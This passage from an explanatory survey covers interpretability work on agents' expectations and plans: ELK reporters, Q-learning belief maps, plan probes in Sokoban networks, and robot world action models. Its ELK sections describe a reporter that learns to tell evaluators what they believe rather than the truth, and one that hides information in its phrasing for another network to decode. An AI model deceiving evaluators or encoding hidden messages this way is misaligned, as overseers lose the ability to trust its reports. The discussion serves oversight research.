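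"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", a problem the paper calls ontology mismatch. The MuZero agent that gives a red room and a blue room the same latent state is a simple example, because no translation of that state could report the room's colour.

Even an honest reporter helps only if the overseer asks the right question. *Is ELK enough?*, a forum post that responds to the vault example, considers plans that feed false data to every sensor. If the diamond stays in the vault during such a plan, the direct translator correctly reports that it is there. The overseer would have to ask about the sensors to learn that they no longer work.

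### What the narrator solves

Somniloquy's narrator avoids part of the vault problem. It works from the simulator's true state, so its descriptions stay correct when the camera is blocked or an object is inside a closed drawer. If DreamerV3's memory records that a cup went into the drawer, training rewards the translator for using that memory instead of describing only the visible scene.

But the narrator covers only what its rules mention, and it exists only in simulation. Barker and Leonetti note that people or a vision-language model could write the descriptions instead. Training a translator on a real robot would probably require such a source, because a real kitchen has no record of its true state. The labels would then come from a person or model watching footage, and the translator could learn to describe what the footage suggests.

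Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give this difficulty a mathematical form. They separate honesty from truthfulness. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if the agent's own model A, given what the agent has observed, makes y at least as probable as every alternative ŷ:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

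Carrying out a plan and comparing the result with the translation tests whether the translation is truthful. An honest translation of a mistaken world model fails that test, the limitation Barker and Leonetti describe. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same when an agent is capable enough and has enough information to guess Y correctly. DreamerV3's rollouts from images can go wrong within a fraction of a second, so honesty and truthfulness can't be treated as equivalent here.

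They then consider an evaluator that rewards answers it judges to be correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will give the answers the evaluator believes, even when they are false. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce such an agent. For example, an engineer might label simple programs as correct or faulty without error. A network trained on those labels might learn to predict whether programs work or what the engineer would conclude. The difference would show only on a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

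Friedl and colleagues' theorem is less final than their title suggests. It rules out a guarantee for training methods that don't distinguish between agents that perform equally well. It doesn't give the probability of a bad result or rule out methods that examine the agent's internal states, an approach they recommend for future work. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the theorem doesn't cover ontology mismatch.

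### Methods that might separate the two reporters

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* suggests that a language model's internal states can remain informative when its answers are false. Researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually still recover the correct answer. But the researchers deliberately added these errors to otherwise capable models, so the result may not carry over to a system that becomes misleading in some other way.

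*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changes how the language model itself is trained. The model learns to answer under evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. Developers then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This could draw out knowledge that ordinary training hides, but no ideal evaluator has labelled any answers, so the method depends on the model generalizing correctly beyond the best evaluator used in training.

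In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the vault example, offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and pairs the main families of proposals with counterexamples. The Center rejects a method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method fails. This standard is sensible for very capable future systems, but a method that fails it could still improve the readouts of today's world models.

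Abram Demski won a prize for proposing to intervene on the latent state. A researcher makes the smallest change that turns the reporter's answer from "yes" to "no", reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation, and asks further questions. With Somniloquy, a researcher could edit an imagined state until the cup's location in the translation changed from the sink to the counter, and then continue the rollout. If the robot's imagined hand later found the cup on the counter, the translation would be tied to something the dynamics model uses. If only the wording changed, the translator would be responding to some incidental feature. Liu and Chen ran this kind of test, without a translator, by editing the velocities of bouncing discs.

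Another family of proposals rewards answers that help a second AI system, for instance by letting it guess the predictor's latent state. *TinyNLA*, a small project by one developer, applies a related idea to language models. One network describes a latent state in plain English, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The descriptions scored 16% on the project's measure of success, compared with 7% for summaries of the text the model had processed. The results are modest and the source is informal, but the method has the advantage over Somniloquy's test that it checks a sentence against the latent state without requiring knowledge of what is true in the world.

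A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the sentence means what it appears to mean. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter could hide information in its phrasing, and the reconstructing network could learn the code. A person would read "the cup is in the sink" while the network used the word order to recover something else. Having a different network paraphrase each sentence before reconstruction would remove some of these codes.

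### Recording expected outcomes during training

Somniloquy can translate an agent's expectations because DreamerV3 predicts future states. A Q-learning agent learns only a Q-value for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest value, without predicting what will follow. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, after ordinary training, one cannot in general recover the future such an agent expects.

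The proof uses a small example. From the starting state s₀, the agent can move up to s₁ or down to s₂. In either state it chooses once more, earning 2 points for the better action and 1 for the worse. Moving up and moving down therefore both have a Q-value of 2, and that value doesn't reveal whether the agent expects to pass through s₁ or s₂.

The example shows only that a value alone is not enough. Someone who also knew the rules of the environment could follow the highest Q-values to see what will happen, but an agent trained on unusual data may have learned its values from quite different futures. Letcher and colleagues' method for recovering dynamics also requires more than the Q-values, including the reward function.

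Yau and colleagues therefore collect the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value they keep a belief map, H(s, a), which lists how often the agent expects to visit every later combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Both update after each step, in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

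Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value there, and 1₍s,a₎ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If both tables start at zero, the Q-value always equals the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward. In the tiny example, the belief map for moving up contains one visit to s₁, and the map for moving down contains one visit to s₂. Both give a value of 2, but the maps show which future each value came from.

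In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. The poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map explains why: it contained too many futures in which drawing a card led to going over 21. Simulating the real game would not have revealed this pessimism, since the real cards did not cause it.

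For agents that store their Q-values in tables, a belief map is more closely linked to behaviour than any translation of DreamerV3's rollouts, because the agent chooses actions by its Q-values and the map accounts for them exactly. This exact match is no longer guaranteed when neural networks replace the tables, because networks start from random values, though Yau and colleagues report that the maps remained informative in practice. A belief map also merges alternative futures into one set of totals, so it doesn't show which states would follow one another. The agent never consults the map, which researchers keep as a record of the experience behind the Q-values.

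Yau and colleagues call these futures intended outcomes, but an agent can expect something without intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose, for example, that a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, and the patient dies. Withholding surgery would not become just as good if it were also guaranteed to kill the patient, so the robot didn't intend the death. If the robot had foreseen the death, a belief map would still list it among the expected outcomes. A translated rollout also doesn't separate expected outcomes from intended ones, so an overseer who reads that a robot will spill wine on the carpet shouldn't conclude that it wants to.

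### Showing people what the agent expected

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether people understand an agent better when they can see what it expected. They added a second network, a reverse world model, to DreamerV3. It trains on recorded sequences played backwards, so it learns to predict the state that came before:

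Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

Suppose a person wanted the agent to take a different action. The ordinary world model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model then generates a picture of the situation that should have come before it. The person can compare this picture with the real situation to look for differences.

In the study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a version of Crafter with invented recipes that could include lava. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained the agents in worlds that never changed, then altered those worlds. Every participant saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. The other 33 saw only the video and snapshots. To explain the failure, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess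 had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Change to the world | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The differences are large, and each is statistically significant. People who saw the pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and they took about the same time.

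The study measured whether people could identify what had changed in the world, not whether the pictures were faithful to the agent. Each agent had trained in a single unchanging world, so the reverse model had mostly learned what that world normally looked like. Participants could find the missing or moved object by comparing two pictures. A photograph of the original world, taken without access to the agent, might have helped them just as much. A third group given such photographs would show whether the agent's model contributed anything.

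The link between the generated picture and the policy is also indirect. In the recorded data, the probability that the reverse model learns is proportional to

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ) × Pr(sₜ)

where π is the behaviour that produced the recordings. The middle factor favours situations in which the agent used to take the desired action, which is why the picture can be informative. But the recordings include earlier versions of the policy, and the last factor favours situations that were simply common. To find out whether the picture shows what the agent needed, a researcher could recreate the pictured situation and check whether the agent then takes the desired action. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could steer agents by changing the environment in this way, but they didn't test it. The pictures increased people's trust even though the agent failed in every video, so a convincing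 picture with no connection to the policy might well have increased it too.

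## Sokoban agents: plans read from networks with and without a world model

Somniloquy describes rollouts from a network trained to predict, but an agent can also plan without one. Researchers have found long plans inside a network that plays the puzzle Sokoban, although nobody trained it to predict the next board. These plans are easier to read than most imagined rollouts, and changing them changes what the agent does. They consist of moves rather than scenes, though, so it is debatable whether they count as imagination.

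### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the player loses 0.1 points per step, earns 1 point for placing a box on a target and earns 10 for finishing the level. The player scores more by finishing quickly, but has to look far enough ahead to avoid getting stuck.

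The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with a vector of 32 numbers for every square. The network updates each square's vector using the vectors of the squares around it. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

The DRC is a model-free agent. It is trained to earn reward, not to predict the next board, and has no component built to predict the state that follows an action. Yet it rivals MuZero at Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its success rate rose by 4.7% with six thinking steps, in which researchers show it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Extra time would help an agent that searches for a solution, but it might also help one that only needs more calculation to recognise the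 position. Telling these apart requires looking inside the network.

### Two facts about every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They suspected that the DRC would store a plan square by square, so they probed for two facts about each square:

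- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which side it will next do so.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

Each probe chooses between up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could determine it only after the level ended. They recorded 3,000 levels and trained linear probes to predict the answer for each square from the network's 32 numbers for that square. Each probe has only 160 parameters, which leaves it little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes given the raw board instead did far worse. Giving the original probes the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the network seems to store what will happen at each square in that square's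 own numbers.

The answers form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. These maps often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, with more in the agent's path than in the boxes' paths. Nearly all the mistakes disappear as the level goes on.

### What changes during thinking time

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. At each tick, they used F1 to compare the decoded map with what the agent later did. F1 falls when the map misses a move that happens or contains one that doesn't. The score rose over the 15 ticks.

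Their corridor test is more convincing, because a network that was just slow to take in the board might show the same improvement. In this test, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a quick point but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two thinking steps to reach that level at 10 squares and three at 14. In the decoded maps, the planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changed when the path reached the mouth. A search that spreads across the board a few squares at a time would behave like this.

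Other maps show the plan changing in response to problems. In one, two boxes were heading for the same target until the network rerouted one. When the researchers added a wall in the middle of a level, the planned route moved around it. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan changed in only some levels. Routes between boxes and targets formed even on boards with no agent. These are selected examples on handmade levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

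### Editing the map

To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues edited it. If g is the network's vector for a square, and w is the direction in which a probe detects an answer such as "never", the edit is

g′ = g + w

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short way. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short way and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

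| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe direction | Agent's path: random vector | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance of the short route leaves the long route as the obvious alternative. Their success varied widely between vectors. The probe directions still worked much more often, except for box routes in the first layer. In the maps decoded after successful edits, the arrows followed the long route, which suggests that the agent had adopted a new plan and not just abandoned the old one.

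### Box moves 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar probes on the hardest standard levels. Their box probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That figure counts only moves the agent made, so predicted moves that never happened don't lower it. Over all steps, F1 was 86.4% for the boxes' routes and 72.3% for the agent's path.

The 50 steps are less remarkable than they seem beside DreamerV3's rollouts, which can go wrong within a fraction of a second, because the two tasks are very different. In Sokoban, the boxes move only when the agent pushes them, and the map records where the agent is going to push them. The agent therefore makes the plan come true by keeping to it, which doesn't help a model predict how a pole will swing.

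These researchers also tried the harder task of changing one step of a plan on ordinary levels, instead of a whole route on handmade ones. Editing a box's direction changed the real push as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if a case counted as a success when any of the three alternative directions worked. Edits to the agent's path succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures. Edits to a box's direction seemed to fail mainly when the requested push would have trapped the box. The rest of the map still contained the old plan, and when the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better route.

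The map can also explain behaviour that looks pointless. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the map's F1 was 51% when such a circle began, compared with 68% at similar moments without one. The F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 when the agent didn't circle. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent evidently circles to gain time while its plan is incomplete, which nobody could tell from its moves alone.

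It is less clear whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think it does, because routes compete and bad ones disappear. Taufeeque and colleagues count a process as search only if it generates several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the network, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense.

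### How the network draws its map

A later paper from the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains much of the mechanism without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and the researchers inspected all of them by hand. In 20 channels, a high number means a box on that square will go in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

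Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the path channels' larger effect isn't only due to there being more of them. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe.

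The network extends a path with kernels, small tables of weights that determine how much each neighbouring square contributes. Here is a simplified version for a plan that uses only pushes to the right, R, and pushes down, D. Let x count squares to the right and y count squares downwards. At each update,

R′(x, y) = a[R(x − 1, y) + R(x + 1, y)] + b[D(x, y − 1) + D(x + 1, y)] − cD(x, y) + E(x, y)

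The terms R(x − 1, y) and D(x, y − 1) extend a path forwards, because either push would bring a box to this square, from which it could continue to the right. The terms R(x + 1, y) and D(x + 1, y) extend a path backwards, because a push to the right from here would take a box to a square where the path already continues. The weight a is larger than b, so paths tend to run straight. The term −cD(x, y) makes directions on the same square suppress each other until one dominates. E comes from the board, starting paths near boxes and targets and taking negative values at obstacles. The real network adds further directions and passes the sums through several gates.

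Negative numbers travel through the same kernels. When a path runs into a wall, the negative number there weakens the arrow before it, then the one before that, until another route can replace the blocked one. The researchers tested this by making the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network drew a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring arrow from weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels.

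This partly resolves the disagreement about search. Routes compete, but the network doesn't need to calculate how good each one is before it chooses. In one experiment, researchers gave it two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short, it chose the shorter one. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect sooner. A verbal explanation that it "chose this route because it is shorter" would fit nearly every level but misdescribe how it chose.

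### A small board worked by hand

This invented board has one box and a wall around the outside. The agent can reach the target in seven moves.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | | | |
| 2 | | box | | |
| 3 | | | wall | wall |
| 4 | | | | target |

Pushing the box right twice would permanently trap it in the corner at D2. The solution is to push it down twice and then right twice.

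A reader can find the map by hand, using whole arrows instead of numbers and considering only pushes down and to the right. The box's square starts with both arrows, and C4, the only free square next to the target, starts with a right arrow. At each tick, every path grows by one square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. No path can include a push that would require the box or the agent to be inside a wall. If a path reaches a square from which no push can follow, the arrow that led there disappears at the next tick.

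| Tick | Down arrows | Right arrows | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B2 | B2, C4 | Paths start at the box and the target |
| 1 | B2, B3 | B2, C2, B4, C4 | The downward path meets the path from the target |
| 2 | B2, B3 | B2, C2, B4, C4 | The rightward path reaches D2, a dead end |
| 3 | B2, B3 | B2, B4, C4 | The arrow on C2 disappears |
| 4 | B2, B3 | B4, C4 | The right arrow on B2 disappears |

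The four remaining arrows give the solution. The correct route was complete after one tick because its two halves grew at the same time. At that point, the map also contained right arrows on B2 and C2, and an agent that followed both would have pushed the box into the corner. Extra time to think can therefore keep the agent from failing a level.

### Moves without scenes

The map contains all four arrows at once. The procedure never needed a board with the box on B4 and the agent on A4, ready to push it right. A person can draw that scene by following the arrows from the current board, but only by applying the rules of Sokoban, and the scene may never have existed in the network.

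With a second box, the arrows for the boxes wouldn't determine the order of events. If the two routes don't cross, the agent could finish either box first or alternate between them. The real network has separate channels for moves within about ten steps and for later ones, which gives a rough idea of timing. The researchers say they can't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another. An animation of the plan would have to pick an order, and viewers would assume the agent expected that order.

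The mechanism the researchers found can produce routes without storing future boards, so a good plan is not evidence that the network stores them. A decoder trained to draw future boards could therefore fail here, as one did on the chess network. The network might still store future boards, since the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels and describe their account as partial.

Bush and colleagues suggest that the map might count as an "implicit" world model. This has some basis. The kernels contain the rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and negative numbers stop paths at walls, so *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the kernels as part of a transition model. But the map is not an imagined rollout, because it contains no sequence of predicted states, and half of it grows backwards from the target, an order in which the game can't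 be played. "Plan" is a more accurate word for it than "imagination", which fits only in the loose sense that the map represents events that haven't happened yet.

Claims about implicit world models can also rest on much weaker evidence. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) makes small changes to scenes from Crafter and records how a model-free agent's value estimate responds. It concludes that the value function forms a world model. But a value estimate can respond to an object even if the network predicts none of the steps between that object and the reward.

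### Predicting what an agent will do next

An overseer may care more about whether a plan helps to predict the agent than about what to call it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares four Sokoban agents on this point. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan with a world model. MuZero uses a fixed search procedure. Thinker has extra actions that operate its world model, so it learns to plan in the same way as it learns to play. The other two agents are the DRC and IMPALA, an ordinary model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

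For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network, the predictor, on up to 50,000 recorded steps. One task was to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted only if all five were correct. The other was to predict an event, namely whether the agent would stand on a blue square within five steps. The researchers chose an empty square at random and painted it blue, which did not affect the game. The predictor always received the current board and action. The table shows how much adding information from inside the agent improved its predictions.

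| Agent | Information from inside the agent | Predicting five actions | Predicting the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The rollout its search visited most | Accuracy rose from 40% to 87% | Large gain |
| Thinker | All its rollouts and a summary of its search | Gain similar to MuZero's | Large gain |
| DRC | Its memory at every tick | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Its last convolutional layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

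If errors on the five actions were independent, MuZero's improvement would correspond to a rise in accuracy from about 83% to 97% on each action. Accuracy stays below 100% partly because MuZero searches again before every move and may revise its plan.

Chung and colleagues modified MuZero for this comparison by giving it Thinker's world model and penalising errors in the predicted board, so the predictor could process the boards in its rollouts like real ones. Ordinary MuZero's imagined states might be much less useful for predicting the event, because value equivalence allows them to leave out a blue square that has no effect on reward. The planned actions would be readable in either version, and the experiment doesn't separate their contribution from that of the imagined boards.

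The DRC's results were modest, even though Bush and colleagues decoded detailed maps from a DRC. The difference is probably due partly to how the networks were read. Bush and colleagues trained probes to decode a chosen fact about a chosen square, while Chung and colleagues' predictor had to learn to extract the plan from a large block of numbers. Chung and colleagues' DRC had also trained for only 25 million steps, compared with 250 million for the one that Bush and colleagues studied, so its plans may have been less developed. The comparison therefore shows that explicit plans are easier to use, but it doesn't show that the DRC's memory contains little about its future.

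Chung and colleagues suggest that the DRC's memory didn't help predict the event because the agent ignores the blue square. That can't be the whole explanation, because the predictor already had the blue square's position from the current board and needed only the path from the agent. The agent's map contains a path, but it shows whether the agent will step on a square at some point, not whether it will do so within five steps.

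### A simulation run by an observer

Chung and colleagues also made predictions about the DRC and IMPALA agents without reading their internal states. Alongside each agent, they trained a world model that the agent never used. They ran the agent's policy inside this model for five steps and gave the rollout to the predictor. This predicted both actions and events better than reading MuZero's or Thinker's plans did. The world model was nearly perfect, so the agents behaved in it almost exactly as they would in the real game.

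Then they made the world model worse in three ways:

- They made the network much smaller. In one of its rollouts, the agent pushed a box across a wall, and the blue square vanished.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing. The model couldn't represent chance, and the agent gradually faded from its pictures.
- They displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position. The agent then disappeared from the predicted boards altogether.

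Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less for agents with explicit plans than for simulated agents. An agent intends to follow its plan even if the plan was made with a faulty model, so the plan can predict the agent's actions even when it gets their outcomes wrong. In a faulty simulation, the policy receives boards unlike any it was trained on and may do things it would never do in the real game. Results for predicting the event were mixed, because predicting where the agent will be also requires the correct outcomes of its actions.

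Good simulations are also harder to get outside puzzles. The observer's model must produce the same kind of input the agent receives, which for a self-driving car means realistic camera images. Simulating an agent that plans is harder still, because the agent must plan again at every simulated step. Chung and colleagues didn't try this with MuZero or Thinker.

Even a perfect simulation of an agent's behavior can omit what the agent expects to happen. Suppose MuZero's own world model wrongly lets boxes pass through walls. Its rollout would show a box going through a wall, which would explain why the agent is about to push it there. An observer's accurate simulation would correctly show the box staying put when pushed against the wall, but not the mistaken expectation behind the push. If an observer's model of the DRC wrongly let boxes pass through walls, its rollout would also show a box going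 through a wall, but this would reveal nothing about the DRC, which has learned to end its paths at walls.

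## Robots that generate video of the future before acting

A world action model is a network that predicts future video together with a robot's next actions. Engineers usually start with a video generator trained on internet footage and train it further on recordings of people operating a robot. The network outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the network runs again. Unlike the Sokoban network's map of moves, the video shows whole scenes that anyone can watch. Whether the video is connected to the robot's next movement depends on the network's design, and in some of these robots it is not.

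### Four ways to connect video and action

Write o for the current camera image, l for the instruction, v for the future video and a for the action chunk. A robot that generates the video first and then chooses its actions follows

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv

The factor p(v | o, l) is used to generate a video, and p(a | o, l, v) to generate actions that match it. In practice, the network samples one video instead of summing over all possible videos. It works on compressed frames, which a decoder converts to pixels only when someone wants to view the video.

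In joint generation, the network produces the video and the actions in parallel, starting both from noise and removing it over several passes. At each pass, the action module takes the partly denoised video as input, so the imagined future can influence the actions. But the sharp video that a person would watch is ready only when the actions are. If the video module also takes the partly denoised actions as input, the video may partly depict a movement that was already determined.

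A design that needs less compute runs the video model just far enough to get its internal features for the future frames, and gives those to the action module. The design that needs the least compute predicts video only during training. At test time it computes actions directly from the current image, and doesn't use any video that engineers separately generate with it.

| Design | What the action module reads | Could the visible video influence the action? |
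|---|---|---|
| Video first, then action | The finished video, in compressed form | Yes |
| Joint generation | The video at each stage of denoising | Only through its unfinished versions |
| Internal features | Activations from an early stage of prediction | No, but the video and the action could share a cause |
| Prediction in training only | Features of the current image | No |

### Training on video without imagining it

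Robots that imagine before acting might do well because they imagine, or because learning to predict video taught them how objects move. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, separated the two explanations. They combined a video model of 5 billion parameters with an action module of 1 billion and trained both with the loss

L = L_act + λL_vid

Each term uses flow matching, a form of diffusion. Let y be the real actions or the real future frames, ε random noise and τ a noise level between 0 and 1. The network receives a mixture

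y_τ = (1 − τ)y + τε

and learns to output ε − y, the direction from the clean data to the noise. In Fast-WAM, the action module can read the current frame but not the future ones, so the engineers can leave the future frames out at test time without changing what the action module receives.

Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three versions built from the same parts. They tested all four on RoboTwin, a simulator with more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and LIBERO, a simulator with 40 tasks for one-armed robots.

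| Version | Video prediction in training | Future video at test time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Generated with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Leaving out video training lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and about 4 on LIBERO, while leaving out imagination at test time lowered them by less than 1 point or not at all. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time. The three versions with video training did similarly well, and Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the version that generated video first.

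The averages are similar because large differences on individual tasks nearly cancel out. In two settings with 100 trials per task in each, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% and 97% of trials, compared with 50–57% for the two imagining versions. When the task was to put a stapler on a pad, the imagining versions succeeded in 81–89% of trials and Fast-WAM in 77% and 64%. So the imagined video, or training with it, seems to change what the robot does.

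The experiment shows that engineers can train a robot to perform well without generating video of the future. But each version is a separately trained network, so the result doesn't show that a robot trained to use its generated video ignores it. A robot that uses its video may perform no better than one trained without it, but false video would impair only the robot that uses it.

### A gain from looking three seconds ahead

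Wang, An and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *GlanceWAM*, with a robot that generates one frame showing the scene about three seconds ahead. The network generates this frame in the background and reuses it for about four action chunks of 0.8 seconds each, so the robot never has to wait for it. In training, the action module receives a real frame from a random moment up to three seconds later, along with how far ahead that moment is. This teaches the module to keep using a generated frame as the moment it shows gets closer.

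GlanceWAM succeeded in 72.2% of 1,200 episodes across 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, in kitchens and with objects that were not in the training data. A version with the same video model and training data but no lookahead succeeded in 64.4%. The difference of 7.8 percentage points is the paper's headline gain.

The lookahead explains only part of that gain. Reading features from four layers of the video model instead of one accounts for 0.7 points. The version without a lookahead also improved, to 65.7%, when trained to predict frames 1.6–2.4 seconds ahead instead of 0.8. The single-layer GlanceWAM's 71.5% is still a substantial gain of about 6 points over that improved baseline. Two repeated runs of GlanceWAM gave 71.4% and 71.2%.

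The length of the lookahead seems to matter. Success was 66.3% with a frame 1.4 seconds ahead, barely above the better baseline, and peaked at 71.6% with a frame three seconds ahead. Wang and colleagues argue that a scene hardly changes during one action chunk, so a prediction that covers only the chunk adds little to the current image. Fast-WAM's imagining versions predicted only as far as their action chunk, which may be one reason imagining didn't help them.

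### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Another reason is that Fast-WAM's tests were close to its training data. RoboTwin's training set had 27,500 demonstrations, most from randomised scenes like those in the test. On LIBERO, every version with video training scored near the maximum. RoboCasa, by contrast, provided 50 demonstrations per task and tested the robot in new kitchens.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*. They kept Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and compared a version that could use the future frames when generating actions (joint generation) with one that could not. Both did well on ordinary LIBERO tasks. The researchers then changed the camera, lighting, objects or instructions, cut the demonstrations to 10 per task, or excluded a whole group of tasks from training.

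| Test | Actions can't read the future | Actions read the future | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 97.8% | 0.9 |
| Altered scenes and instructions (LIBERO-Plus) | 53.8% | 67.7% | 14.0 |
| 10 demonstrations per task | 88.5% | 97.0% | 8.5 |
| Held-back tasks, no data | 2.1% | 6.3% | 4.2 |
| Held-back tasks, video without actions | 5.9% | 69.9% | 64.0 |

The explanation for the last row is that videos of a new task teach the video model what doing the task looks like. An action module that can read the predicted future then only has to find movements that produce it, which it has practised on other tasks. Without that prediction, the module can't use most of what the video model has learned.

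These results largely reconcile Fast-WAM with GlanceWAM. Test-time prediction adds little when the robot has plenty of similar experience, and more when the situation is new. That matters because an overseer would most want to check a plan in unfamiliar situations, where the imagined future probably has the most influence.

Scores from different papers are much harder to compare. On RoboCasa with 50 demonstrations per task, the GlanceWAM paper's baseline without a lookahead scored 64.4%, while Fast-WAM scored 49.5% in another team's test. Both learn from video but don't imagine at test time, and the gap between them is about twice the main gain reported for GlanceWAM. Only comparisons within one paper, with the same video model and training data, are strong evidence about the effect of imagination.

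### Predicting the future without showing it

The robots in Zhou and colleagues' study didn't need a finished video to get these benefits. The team took the version that used future frames to choose actions and ran its video model once instead of ten times. On that pass, the positions for future frames contained pure noise. The robot still beat the version without access to those frames by 8.2 to 89.8 points on four tests of generalisation. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

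It may seem odd that a robot can benefit from reading noise. The benefit comes from what the video model computes at those positions. When τ = 1, the mixture y_τ is just ε, so the output that minimises the training loss is

ε − E[y | o, l]

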